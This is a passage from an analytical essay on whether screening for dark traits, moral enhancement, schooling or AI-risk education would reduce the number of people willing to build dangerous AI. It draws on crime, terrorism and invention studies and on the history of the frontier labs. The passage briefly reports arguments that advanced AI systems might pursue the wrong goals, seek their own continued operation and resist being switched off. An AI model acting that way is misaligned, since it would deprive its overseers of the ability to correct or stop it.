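Some of them may not have meant their answers. All seven statements are worded in the same direction, so anyone who agrees with every statement in a survey would end up in this group. In the United States, its members were more likely than the calmest group to want all immigration stopped, and also more likely to think that the death penalty is never justified. This unusual combination of opinions may be a sign of careless answers. However, the spread of scores hardly changed when Petersen and colleagues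 added two statements with the opposite meaning to a later version of their questionnaire. The figures for Canada and Australia may be higher partly because a different company ran the surveys there.

Even a sincere answer does not mean that someone will act on it. Five per cent of American adults is about 13 million people. If one in a thousand of them tried to kill strangers, there would be 13,000 attackers, far more than the United States has ever seen. The surveys asked about behaviour only indirectly. Americans in the group that agreed with nearly everything rated their likelihood of joining an illegal protest almost three points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Petersen and colleagues found that people with a greater need for chaos were more willing to share hostile political rumours, which takes much less effort than building anything.

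The need for chaos was strongest among people who would take risks to gain status and who also felt lonely or low in society. Feeling that one was losing one's own place in society predicted it better than feeling that one's group was losing out. A programme that reduced loneliness and humiliation might therefore make some people less destructive. The researchers did not test such a programme, though, and angry people may become lonely because others avoid them.

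Among people who thought they were at the top of society, or who did not feel lonely, the desire for status no longer predicted a need for chaos. This suggests that a successful AI company founder is unlikely to seek chaos. An engineer who has just lost an important job might be more likely to, as might someone working alone in a future where building AI is cheap.

None of these surveys measures how many people would destroy humanity if they could. Althaus said he knew of no such count, and none seems to have appeared since. He was more concerned about people like Hitler and Stalin, who did not want to end the world but would have done great harm with more power over it.

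### Fanatics who mean well

A person can also do terrible things out of conviction. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* extends Althaus and Baumann's argument from malevolent people to fanatics. It defines fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. Fanatics often sacrifice themselves for their cause, unlike malevolent people, who are usually selfish. The two types overlap most among leaders. The essay attributes eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 largely to fanatical ideologies.

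The essay estimates that there are 500 million to a billion fanatics, but notes that this figure depends on survey answers and on where one draws the line. In its own survey, the team asked 1,084 people in six countries about eternal punishment. They counted respondents who agreed that humanity should create hell if it doesn't exist, chose "forever" as the length of unbearable pain that evil people deserve, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Between 11% and 14% met all three criteria in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Because people had to give three consistent answers, carelessness is a less likely explanation here than in the chaos surveys. But endorsing hell in a questionnaire commits them to nothing, and few respondents will ever be able to build it.

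Few fanatics could build superhuman AI either. The essay lists Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as the only authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, and together they produce about 0.5% of the world's economic output. According to the essay, it is next to impossible for such regimes to catch up with the leading American AI companies. But they might steal a model, or a fanatical movement might take over a state that already has one.

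The essay therefore supports liberal democracy and less polarisation, but suggests that controls on computing power, better protection against theft, and measures to prevent AI-enabled coups would do more. So even people who worry a lot about human motives put much of their hope in limiting access.

In the discussion of the essay, a sociologist objected that danger can also come from confident, apparently rational people who believe their system is good for everyone. The sociologist cited the killing of at least 500,000 people in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, which the United States supported. A co-author of the essay replied that fanatical anti-communism drove that support. The objection still seems relevant to AI, because a founder who is certain that his machine will save humanity may be neither cruel nor hateful.

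### Making everyone more moral

If nobody can reliably identify the few dangerous people, another option is to change everyone. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued for this since 2008, most fully in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They start by observing that it is easier to harm people than to help them. One person with a weapon can kill many people but can rarely save as many. Science gives each person more power to harm, and drugs or other methods that made people cleverer would speed this up.

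Persson and Savulescu think human morality has not kept pace with technology. It evolved in small groups, so people care most about those close to them and about the near future, and feel little more for a million victims than for one. They say education has improved moral behaviour only slowly, but altruism and the sense of fairness partly depend on biology, so drugs or genetic changes might strengthen them. They want urgent research to find a suitable treatment, and do not claim that one already exists.

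The philosopher John Harris objected on grounds of freedom, arguing that a person who cannot choose to do wrong deserves no credit for doing right, and that better reasoning is the proper way to improve behaviour. Persson and Savulescu replied that naturally kind people are no less free than cruel ones.

The practical objections are harder to answer. The people who most need the treatment are the least likely to volunteer, and a government strong enough to force it on everyone would itself be dangerous. The flawed people it is meant to improve would also have to design it and decide who gets it. The treatment may also have unwanted effects. Oxytocin, a hormone that made people more trusting in some early experiments, seemed in others to make them favour their own group, which could make a race between countries worse.

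More than half of the AI projects in the 2020 survey already had a stated aim of benefiting humanity. If a founder wrongly believes that his AI will cure every disease, a drug that made him more altruistic might make him work faster.

### If nobody had dark traits

Without dark traits, fewer people would want to cause harm, and there would probably be fewer reckless leaders. The earlier invented example gives a rough idea of how much danger might remain. In it, six companies each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 26%. If one of them had a malevolent leader who tripled its risk to 15%, the total would be 34%. Replacing that leader with a normal one would bring the total back to 26%, so about three-quarters of the risk would remain. For the replacement to halve the total, the company's risk under the malevolent leader would have to be nearly 40%.

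The calculation leaves out effects on the other companies. Some developers race because they don't trust a rival's leader with superhuman AI. They might slow down if they knew that he was decent, but knowing that would again require a test that nobody can cheat. Narcissistic people also tend to be overconfident, so a world without them might have fewer builders who wrongly think that their AI is safe. But a modest and kind engineer can still make that mistake, and decent people can still distrust each other.

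Althaus and Baumann themselves say that many of the world's biggest problems come mainly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures to coordinate. This fits what is known about today's AI builders, whose stated motives are mostly humanitarian, scientific or competitive. Dark traits therefore probably account for a minority of the risk that a company loses control of its AI, though nobody has measured the share.

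Dark traits probably account for much more of the risk that somebody uses an obedient AI to rule or torment everyone else. Some of that risk would remain without them, because a fanatic might do it out of conviction, and an ordinary person might become a tyrant after gaining power that nobody could take away.

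## Would more schooling reduce the number of builders, or increase it?

Schools reach almost everyone, whereas screening for dark traits covers only a few powerful people. If education made people even slightly less willing to build dangerous AI, it would influence the pupils who will one day run AI companies without anyone having to identify them first.

More schooling might reduce the number of builders in several ways. A pupil who learns to weigh evidence may later be harder to convince that an unsafe AI is safe. History and literature may widen a pupil's sympathy for the strangers whom a catastrophe would kill. Schooling may also lead to a good career, which gives a person more to lose. But people learn to build AI at school and university, so a country that adds university places or improves its science teaching will probably get more people who can build it, whatever happens to their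 motives. Lessons about the dangers of AI are a more targeted measure than general education, and raise different questions.

### Crime falls when pupils stay longer

*Education and crime* (Lochner, 2020), a review of the research, reports that 75% of inmates in American state prisons in 1997 had no high school diploma. This doesn't prove that leaving school made them criminals, because an impatient boy may be more likely both to drop out and to steal.

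Lochner and Moretti (2002), in *The Effect of Education on Crime*, avoided this problem by using changes in compulsory-schooling laws. Between 1914 and 1974, American states changed the number of years that children had to attend school several times, sometimes lowering it. Two men from the same state could therefore face different rules because one was a few years older. A new law doesn't make boys more patient, so if the men it kept in school later commit fewer crimes, the schooling is probably the reason. The method could mislead if states had also hired more police whenever they made children stay longer, but Lochner and Moretti found little sign of that.

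An additional year of schooling lowered the chance that a man was in prison on the day of a census by about 0.1 percentage points for white men and 0.4 for black men, a fall of 10–15% from the usual rates among dropouts. Surveys in which young people reported their own crimes also linked more schooling to less crime, so the fall in imprisonment wasn't just because educated criminals were better at avoiding arrest. Lochner's review includes similar results from Europe.

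| Country | Difference in schooling | Difference in crime |
|---|---|---|
| United States | One more year on average | 11% fewer arrests of men |
| England and Wales | One more year on average | 20–30% fewer convictions of men for property crime |
| Sweden | One more year | Men 7% less likely to have a conviction and 16% less likely to go to prison |
| Italy | Ten percentage points more high school graduates | 4% less property crime |

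The English and Swedish studies also used changes in the law, while the Italian one relied on a weaker comparison between regions.

These results support the first link in the argument by showing that schooling can change how people behave. But the benefit seems to stop at about the point where an AI builder's training starts. In the American data, finishing high school made the most difference and further study made little. The Italian study found no sign that university degrees reduced crime. The laws did not increase the number of boys who finished college. They affected boys who would otherwise have left school early, few of whom were likely to become computer scientists.

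### When skill pays

Lochner and Moretti explain the fall in crime partly by what a criminal gives up. In a simple version of their model, a person who cares only about income spends more time on crime until

R′ = w(s) + ρ(s)·π′·P

Here R′ is the extra income from a little more crime, w is the legal wage for the same time, π′ is the added chance of punishment, and P is the severity of the punishment. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the person gives the future. Both w and ρ can depend on s, the years of schooling. If school leads to better pay or teaches patience, crime has to bring in more money to be worthwhile. Higher wages alone could explain much of the fall in arrests.

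For an AI engineer, P is zero because building AI is legal, and R′ is the salary an AI company pays. Studying computer science probably raises that salary at least as much as it raises pay elsewhere, so in this model, more education could easily make building AI more attractive.

Fraud may be a closer comparison than burglary, because it also rewards skill. Lochner (2004), in *Education, Work, and Crime*, predicted that schooling would reduce white-collar crime less than street crime, or even increase it. He found that arrests for forgery, fraud and embezzlement rose with schooling, though the increase could have been due to chance. Among American women, Cano-Urbina and Lochner (2019), in *The Effect of Education and School Quality on Female Crime*, found that schooling reduced arrests for violent and property crime but not for white-collar crime. A Swedish study, however, found that the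 sons of men who had stayed in school longer because of the reform committed fewer crimes, including fraud. So education doesn't always make skilled wrongdoing more common, but the large reductions are mostly in crimes that need little skill.

The argument that schooling deters people by giving them more to lose also applies less well to a global catastrophe. A burglar risks his future career, and schooling makes that career more valuable. Someone who believes an AI could kill everyone already expects to lose everything if it does, whether or not they have a degree.

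### Educated terrorists

Terrorism is rarer than ordinary crime and more often committed for a cause, which makes it more like building dangerous AI out of conviction. After the September 2001 attacks, many politicians and academics called for more education as a remedy. In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, Krueger and Malečková (2003) found little reason to expect more education to reduce terrorism.

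Part of their evidence came from a poll of 1,357 Palestinian adults in December 2001, during a violent period of the conflict with Israel. Among people who could not read, 72% supported armed attacks on Israeli targets, compared with 86% of those with secondary education. Only about 2% of either group had no opinion, so a difference in willingness to answer doesn't explain the gap.

Supporting an attack is much easier than taking part in one, so Krueger and Malečková also studied members of armed groups, starting with biographies of 129 fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, who died between 1982 and 1994. Of the 78 whose education they could establish, 47% had attended secondary school or gone further, compared with 38% of Lebanese people of similar age. After they adjusted for age and region, the difference was small enough to be chance. Palestinian suicide bombers were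 also more likely than other Palestinians to have finished high school and gone on to college. The 27 Israeli Jews listed as members of a violent underground group in the early 1980s included teachers, engineers, a chemist and a computer programmer.

Krueger and Malečková suggest that terrorism is a violent form of politics, and that educated people participate more in every kind of politics. Armed groups can also choose among volunteers. One Hamas leader complained that so many young men wanted suicide missions that it was hard to select only a few. Recruiters may take a good education as a sign that a volunteer is determined and competent.

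AI companies choose their staff in much the same way, though for a different purpose. If better schooling made half of all engineers unwilling to build superhuman AI, a company could still recruit the most talented people from the other half. It would have trouble only if the remaining engineers were too few or not skilled enough.

The evidence has serious limits, as Krueger and Malečková acknowledge. Their data are patchy and mostly from the Middle East, and they had no equivalent of the compulsory-schooling laws to separate the effect of education from other differences between more and less educated people. Other movements recruit differently. Known jihadists in Western countries have much less education than those in the Muslim world, and so do many right-wing extremists. The studies therefore show that evidence about burglary and assault is a poor guide to crimes motivated by belief,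 but not that education causes terrorism.

What schools teach may matter more than how long pupils stay. Krueger and Malečková cite a report that some religious schools in Pakistan deliberately trained pupils to fight for extremist movements, yet time at these schools would count as progress if education were measured only in years.

### Why so many engineers?

What people study may matter too. For *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009), Gambetta and Hertog collected information on 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of the 284 whose level of education they found, 69% had been to university. They knew the subjects studied by 178 of these university-educated members, and 78 (44%) had chosen engineering.

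In the twelve countries with suitable data, only about 18% of male students studied engineering. The share among the militants was nearly two and a half times as high. In a separate sample of jihadists in Western countries, 13 of the 22 whose subject was known had studied engineering. Missing records could distort these figures, but there is no obvious reason why journalists or police would be more likely to record an engineering degree than a law degree.

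Peaceful Islamist groups also had many engineers, but they had even more doctors and scientists. Among members with degrees in these demanding subjects, engineers made up 40% in the peaceful groups and 77% in the violent ones.

According to Maclean's article *Why do so many jihadis have engineering degrees?*, Gambetta and Hertog favoured an explanation that combines disappointed ambition with a certain way of thinking. Some engineers suggested that terrorists recruit people who can make bombs, but Gambetta and Hertog rejected this because terrorist cells contained far more engineers than bomb-makers.

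The disappointment came from a lack of good jobs. Engineers had high status in many newly independent Muslim countries, but from the 1970s many graduates could not find the careers they expected. Cherif's (2016) review of Gambetta and Hertog's later book describes this as especially painful for people from poor families who had hoped to rise through education. This explanation fits the main exception in the data, Saudi Arabia, where engineers could easily find good work and only two of the 20 militants whose university subject was known were engineers. It fits the Western cases less well.

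The other part of the explanation is that some engineers may want society to be as orderly as a machine. Good Authority's *This is the group that's surprisingly prone to violent extremism* describes how a strict religious ideology can suit this mindset. In left-wing terrorist groups outside the Muslim world, engineers were almost absent and students of the humanities and social sciences were prominent, as Gambetta and Hertog report in *Engineers of jihad*. It isn't clear whether engineering courses encourage the mindset or attract people who already have it. If they only attract such people, adding places on these courses would not make the mindset more common.

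For now, AI engineers are more like the Saudi engineers, because employers compete for them. But if a government expanded science degrees faster than the number of jobs grew, it could produce the disappointed graduates that Gambetta and Hertog's theory describes. Krueger and Malečková describe something similar among Palestinians in the 1980s. The number of working men with at least 12 years of schooling doubled in six years, college graduates' real wages fell by about 30% between 1985 and 1988, and an uprising began in December 1987. However, another uprising began in 2000, after the economy had been improving, so falling wages can't fully explain the uprisings.

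This doesn't mean that an engineer is likely to be dangerous. Gambetta and Hertog stress that militants are a minuscule fraction of all engineers, and the militants they studied wanted political or religious change, not superhuman AI. The finding is most relevant to the hope that a technical education will make people immune to extreme ideas.

### Scientists in a doomsday cult

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, is the best-known case of trained scientists serving an apocalyptic leader. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, had not been to university. His followers included a chemist from the University of Tsukuba, a biologist who had studied at Kyoto University and Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon. Hayashi and several physics graduates were among the five men who released the sarin, which killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

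Asahara was willing to kill on a large scale, and people with scientific training gave the cult the means to do it. More schooling would hardly have helped, because these men had already had some of the best education in Japan and had other careers open to them. If anything, the cult could do so much harm because a wealthy country had trained enough scientists for a few to end up in it.

But Aum's attempts to use biological weapons failed, even though it had money, laboratories and people with relevant training. A cult trying to build superhuman AI today would need far more money and many more specialists than Aum had.

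### More schooling, more inventors

Inventors may resemble AI engineers more than criminals or terrorists do, because inventors' work is also legal, difficult and often well paid. Three studies suggest that education can increase the number of inventors, but some kinds of education do so more than others.

Inventive people may be more likely to choose engineering, so counting engineers' patents isn't enough to show whether their education made them more inventive. To isolate the effect of education, Toivanen and Väänänen (2016), in *Education and invention*, used the distance to the nearest technical university in Finland. Young people who live near one are more likely to study there, and living nearby probably has little to do with natural inventiveness. They found that a master's degree in engineering made people more likely to patent an invention. They estimated that three new technical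 universities led to 20% more US patents by Finnish inventors.

Some of the effect may take a generation to appear. *Parental Education and Invention*, a study of 1.45 million Finns and their parents, similarly used distance and found that children of parents with a master's degree were much more likely to become inventors.

A 1961 reform in Italy changed who could enrol in university courses in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). In *Scientific Education and Innovation*, Bianchi and Giorcelli (2020) studied the people who took STEM degrees as a result. These graduates invented different kinds of things, rose higher in their firms and became more involved in innovation. But some of the strongest students used their degrees to enter jobs that had little to do with patents. More AI graduates could likewise mean more civil servants and doctors who understand AI, as well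 as more builders.

American evidence suggests that ordinary schooling may produce fewer additional inventors than supporters of science teaching would hope. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017), in *Who becomes an inventor in America?*, linked patents to the tax records of 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-average incomes. Growing up around inventors also mattered, but the effect depended on the child's sex and the type of technology. Bell and colleagues think role models or personal contacts explain this better than school quality, because a good school should help with invention in general, not just in one type of technology.

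"Who Becomes an Inventor in America?" concludes that there are many "lost Einsteins", people who would have made important inventions if they had met inventors as children. Their unused talent is a loss for economic growth, but it also means that a successful education policy might greatly increase the number of people able to build dangerous AI.

The effect therefore depends heavily on the kind of education. Keeping teenagers in school until they graduate reduces crime and probably creates few additional AI experts, but few of those teenagers would have built AI anyway. Additional places on engineering degrees reach people who might build it, but these degrees are also the most likely to teach them how, and there is no good evidence that studying engineering makes people less willing to do so.

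Patents are also an imperfect measure of who could build superhuman AI. Most inventors never work on it, and AI companies keep some of their best methods secret instead of patenting them. We therefore can't use Finland's 20% to estimate how many more AI researchers a new university would produce.

### What educated people think of AI

In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, college graduates were more supportive of AI than people with less schooling, though we might expect them to be less supportive if schooling made people more cautious about it. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who ran the survey, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (January 2019) that 57% of college graduates supported developing AI, compared with 29% of people with no more than a high school education. Support was also higher among people who had studied computer science or knew how to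 program.

That survey came years before ChatGPT, and the public has since become more worried. In 2025, half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while a tenth were more excited than concerned. This overall fall in enthusiasm doesn't show whether the gap between graduates and other people has closed.

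Even a lasting gap would not show that education makes people favour AI. Graduates earn more and may expect to gain from the technology rather than lose their jobs to it. People who like computers are also more likely to study them. A fair test would compare otherwise similar people, some of whom got more schooling because of a new law or a nearby university, as the studies of crime and invention did. No such test of attitudes to AI seems to exist.

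Researchers have also used this approach to study attitudes to immigration, which bear on sympathy for strangers. Charlotte Cavaillé and John Marshall found in 2019 that reforms which kept pupils in school longer in several European countries made them less hostile to immigration as adults. But a Swiss study that followed the same people over time found little change in their views as they gained more education, which suggests that tolerant people may just study for longer. Even if schooling does make people more tolerant, that may not reduce the number of builders, because many AI projects already claim to be working for all of humanity.

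Support for AI is different from willingness to build dangerous AI. Someone may want better medical software but oppose superintelligence, and someone who dislikes AI may still accept a well-paid job at a company trying to build superintelligence.

### Adding the two effects together

An example with invented numbers shows how education could reduce willingness and still produce more builders. Suppose 10,000 people have the skills to help build dangerous AI, and 1% of them, or 100 people, would do so. Better education cuts the willing share by 10%, to 0.9%, and raises the number of able people by 20%, to 12,000. There are now 108 people who are both willing and able, an increase of 8%:

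0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08

As in the earlier example about treating founders, nobody has measured either effect, so the real result could be an increase or a decrease.

The total of 108 also depends on education having changed everyone, including the original 10,000, most of whom left school long ago. At first, a reform would leave their 100 willing builders as they were and add 2,000 graduates, 18 of them willing. The total would be 118, and it would fall towards 108 only as better-educated people replaced the older ones. For the total to return to 100 eventually, the additional 2,000 people would have to be only about half as willing as the original group was.

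More skilled people wouldn't necessarily mean more people working in AI, because building a frontier model also takes money and chips. In the earlier model of the labour market, with a supply elasticity of 1.5 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, 20% more people offering to work would lower pay by about 10% and raise employment by about 5%. Existing companies would mainly end up with somewhat larger and cheaper research teams, and some of the additional staff might work on safety. If AI later became cheap enough for individuals to build, a lack of money would no longer stop the skilled people those companies hadn't hired.

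Better judgement could also offset the added risk from a larger group. In the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, a group of 20 had a 97% chance of a mistaken action. If education increased the group to 24 but made everyone's errors 10% smaller, the chance would still be 97%. If errors shrank by more than that, the larger group would be safer than the original. But general schooling would have to improve judgement about a technical question on which leading AI researchers disagree, and it might not help the most overconfident person in the group, who may already have a doctorate.

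## Does teaching people about AI risk stop them building?

If an engineer wrongly believes his AI is safe, a course on the dangers of superhuman AI might persuade him to stop building it, or at least to take precautions.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) surveys objections to the idea that AI is dangerous and says education seems to be the only way to make them less common. He says many doubters have not read the research on AI risk or know only its weakest arguments. Others are experts on AI but not on its safety, and he compares them to a cement specialist, who doesn't necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. He thinks an intelligent person who studied the best work on the subject would find it hard to remain unconvinced.

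But a course would probably not remove some of the causes Yampolskiy lists. An AI researcher's salary, reputation and shares may all depend on the technology's continued progress, which makes it hard to accept that the product might be unsafe. He also describes others, some of whom may fully understand the danger: people who would gamble on a superintelligence turning out harmless, people who think the smarter beings should win, and developers who fear that precautions would let less careful groups finish first.

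Education can reduce the number of builders only if it changes their beliefs and the new beliefs change what they do. Most studies have measured only beliefs.

### Can arguments change researchers' minds?

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Many knew little about AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same things, such as their own continued operation.

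Experts who knew less also tended to worry less. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. This fits Yampolskiy's theory, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. The correlations were mostly modest, and the sample included safety researchers, who learn these terms as part of their work.

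Field's survey also included an experiment that avoids this problem. Each expert read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology: an explanation of AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy, and a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was an ordinary news article about preventing the misuse of AI. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

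The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. It also tested a few pages, which is much less than a course, so it doesn't show that teaching fails. It does suggest that researchers who have spent years thinking about AI will rarely change their minds after reading one article.

A long conversation may work better. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and presented arguments that advanced systems might pursue the wrong goals and resist being switched off. Of the 58 who were later asked or gave a clear answer, 24 said they had changed their minds about something during the interview. Five or six months later, 51% of those who replied to a follow-up said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Only 12 of 82, or 15%, said it had led them to do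 anything new at work.

Surprisingly, none of those 12 had expressed an interest in safety research during the interview. Eleven researchers who had expressed a conditional interest answered the follow-up question about work, and none of them had done anything new. These groups are too small to support a theory about why, but the results are a reason not to treat interest as a sign that somebody will change jobs.

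The interviews had no comparison group, and the researchers may have wanted to please an interviewer who had given them an hour of attention. "Something new at work" could mean reading a paper or starting a safety project. Nobody measured how many people stopped building more capable AI. Many of the researchers believed that governments, companies or other scientists would deal with the danger, which gave them a reason to keep working even if they accepted that it exists.

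Gates suggests in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that researchers with established careers have more settled worldviews than younger people, and that changing the researchers' minds takes careful individual discussion. If so, teaching might have more influence on students choosing a career than on the executives who will decide whether to build superhuman AI in the next few years.

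The Harvard event mentioned earlier also had its largest effect on newcomers. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which he also co-wrote, 89 people answered the survey both before and after the talk and discussion. Nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimate of the danger, and none lowered it. Among the ten who rated their knowledge as expert, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

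There was no comparison group, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from social pressure in a room full of worried people. Most of the audience was from outside academia, and the survey did not ask whether anyone worked on AI. Still, if people who know the arguments well are the hardest to persuade, education will have little further effect on companies whose leaders have known the arguments for years.

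### The companies that worried people founded

People who already believed that superhuman AI could be catastrophic founded three of the leading AI companies. This is the best evidence against the argument for education.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, including its dangers. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. He and Hassabis had found Peter Thiel, one of their first major investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute) helped to run.

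In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Three months later he emailed Elon Musk, who had also warned publicly about AI. In the email, which Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made public, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Musk and Altman as its chairmen.

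The founders soon distrusted one another as well. In a 2017 email that also came out in the lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever told Musk that he and Greg Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They also feared that the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI would let Musk become a dictator.

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper on how AI systems might cause accidents. Anthropic calls its strategy a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the front than to leave that place to others.

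None of these founders needed a course to learn that superhuman AI might be dangerous, and warnings about it may have helped to start their companies. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the claim about funding fits the story of the Singularity Summit.

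An argument that superhuman AI would be powerful enough to end the world also implies that it could cure diseases, earn a fortune or defeat a rival. Some people who hear it will want to prevent the technology, while others will want to control it.

We can't tell from these three companies what education does on average. We know about the worried people who founded them because the companies became famous. Others may have read the same arguments and quietly chosen different careers. Hassabis and Legg were already interested in building intelligent machines, so they might have started DeepMind even if they had never worried about the risks. But even if nearly everyone who learned about the danger stayed away from AI, the few who founded leading companies could outweigh the rest. Education can therefore make the average person less willing to build dangerous AI without making the world safer.

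### "Better us than someone careless"

A founder can accept that superhuman AI is dangerous and still conclude that he should build it. He believes that someone else will build it if he doesn't, that he would be more careful, and that his company has a real chance of finishing first.

Suppose that whoever finishes first without him has a probability r of causing a catastrophe, while his own company would have a lower probability, c. If he enters, he has a chance s of finishing first, but his presence makes the others hurry and raises their risk by d. Entering lowers the total risk only if

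s·(r − c) > (1 − s)·d

If, to take invented numbers, r is 20%, c is 10% and s is a quarter, his entry lowers the total risk from 20% to 17.5%, provided nobody else changes. But if the competition raises the other companies' risk from 20% to more than about 23.3%, the world would be safer without him. If he has overestimated his own caution and c is really 18%, a rise to only about 20.7% would cancel the benefit.

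Every founder has to estimate these numbers and has reasons to favor himself. The people most likely to found a company are those who most overestimate how much safer it would be, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. Teaching founders about the dangers of AI might make the problem worse, because it could raise their estimate of r, the danger from everyone else, without changing how safe they think their own company would be.

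Critics of the AI companies think that trying to create a safer builder produced three builders instead of one, each of which gives the others a reason to hurry. The founders of OpenAI feared Google and DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic did not want to leave the frontier to OpenAI. Good intentions may also not last. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking more independence from Google, partly because they did not want a single company to control powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 because it needed far more money than donors had given.

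The companies' defenders reply that Google would have built powerful AI anyway, and that much safety research requires access to the most capable models. The companies employ many of the leading safety researchers, publish some of their failures and can tell governments what the systems do. Concern about risk has also sometimes changed what the companies did. Anthropic says that it trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up progress. It released Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had made a similar system available to the public, so its caution delayed only its own product.

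A safety method from 2017 supports both sides, because it made AI systems easier to direct and also made building them more profitable. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, trained an AI by asking people which of two short clips of its behaviour they preferred. They wanted to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used a version of this method to turn a program that predicts text into a helpful assistant, ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money and competitors into the field.

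The dispute may never be settled, because nobody can rerun history without these companies. Whoever is right, intelligent people who took the danger seriously could still find a respectable argument for building, so teaching people about AI risk doesn't necessarily stop them.

### A class that changed what students ate

Moral arguments sometimes change what people do, even when the change is inconvenient. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested this in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read a philosophical article, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion.

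The researchers then used 13,642 campus restaurant receipts to check what 495 of the students actually bought. Among students who studied meat, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat before the class, and 45% did afterwards. Among those who studied charity, the figure was 52% both times. The class also changed opinions. Afterwards, 43% of the students who studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who studied charity.

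In a later experiment, the same team found a similar fall, from 51% to 42%, and no change among students who had not had the lesson. In a separate experiment, Andrew Jalil and colleagues found that a single talk, mainly about meat's effects on climate and health, reduced students' meat purchases by several percentage points for three years. So the effect is probably real, and it can last.

The fall from 52% to 45% means meat purchases became about 13% less common. If a course reduced the share of able actors willing to build dangerous AI by the same proportion, and the number of able actors tripled every year, the course would delay the danger by about seven weeks. That delay would require every potential builder to take the course, including those in other countries and those who are already rich.

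The comparison probably overstates how much teaching would deter engineers. A student who gives up a hamburger can buy a bean burrito at the same counter, but an engineer who gives up frontier AI may lose much of his income, his colleagues and the work he is best at. The engineer can also see building as the ethical choice if he believes that someone careless would otherwise do it, and the student has no similar reason to eat the hamburger.

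Even professional ethicists don't always act on their conclusions. In an earlier survey of American professors by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals is morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists reported eating it at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of professors outside philosophy. The meals were self-reported, and the difference between the two groups' meals could be due to chance. Understanding the argument professionally seems to have changed the ethicists' opinions much more than their diet.

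### What the insiders did in 2026

Employees of frontier AI companies know more about the technology than almost anyone a course could reach. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance too fast for people to understand or control it. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

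The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signers that day. It contained 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous.

| Employer | Signers on 28 July |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |

By the next day, the number of signers had passed 1,200, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Besides safety researchers, they included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and people who train the models.

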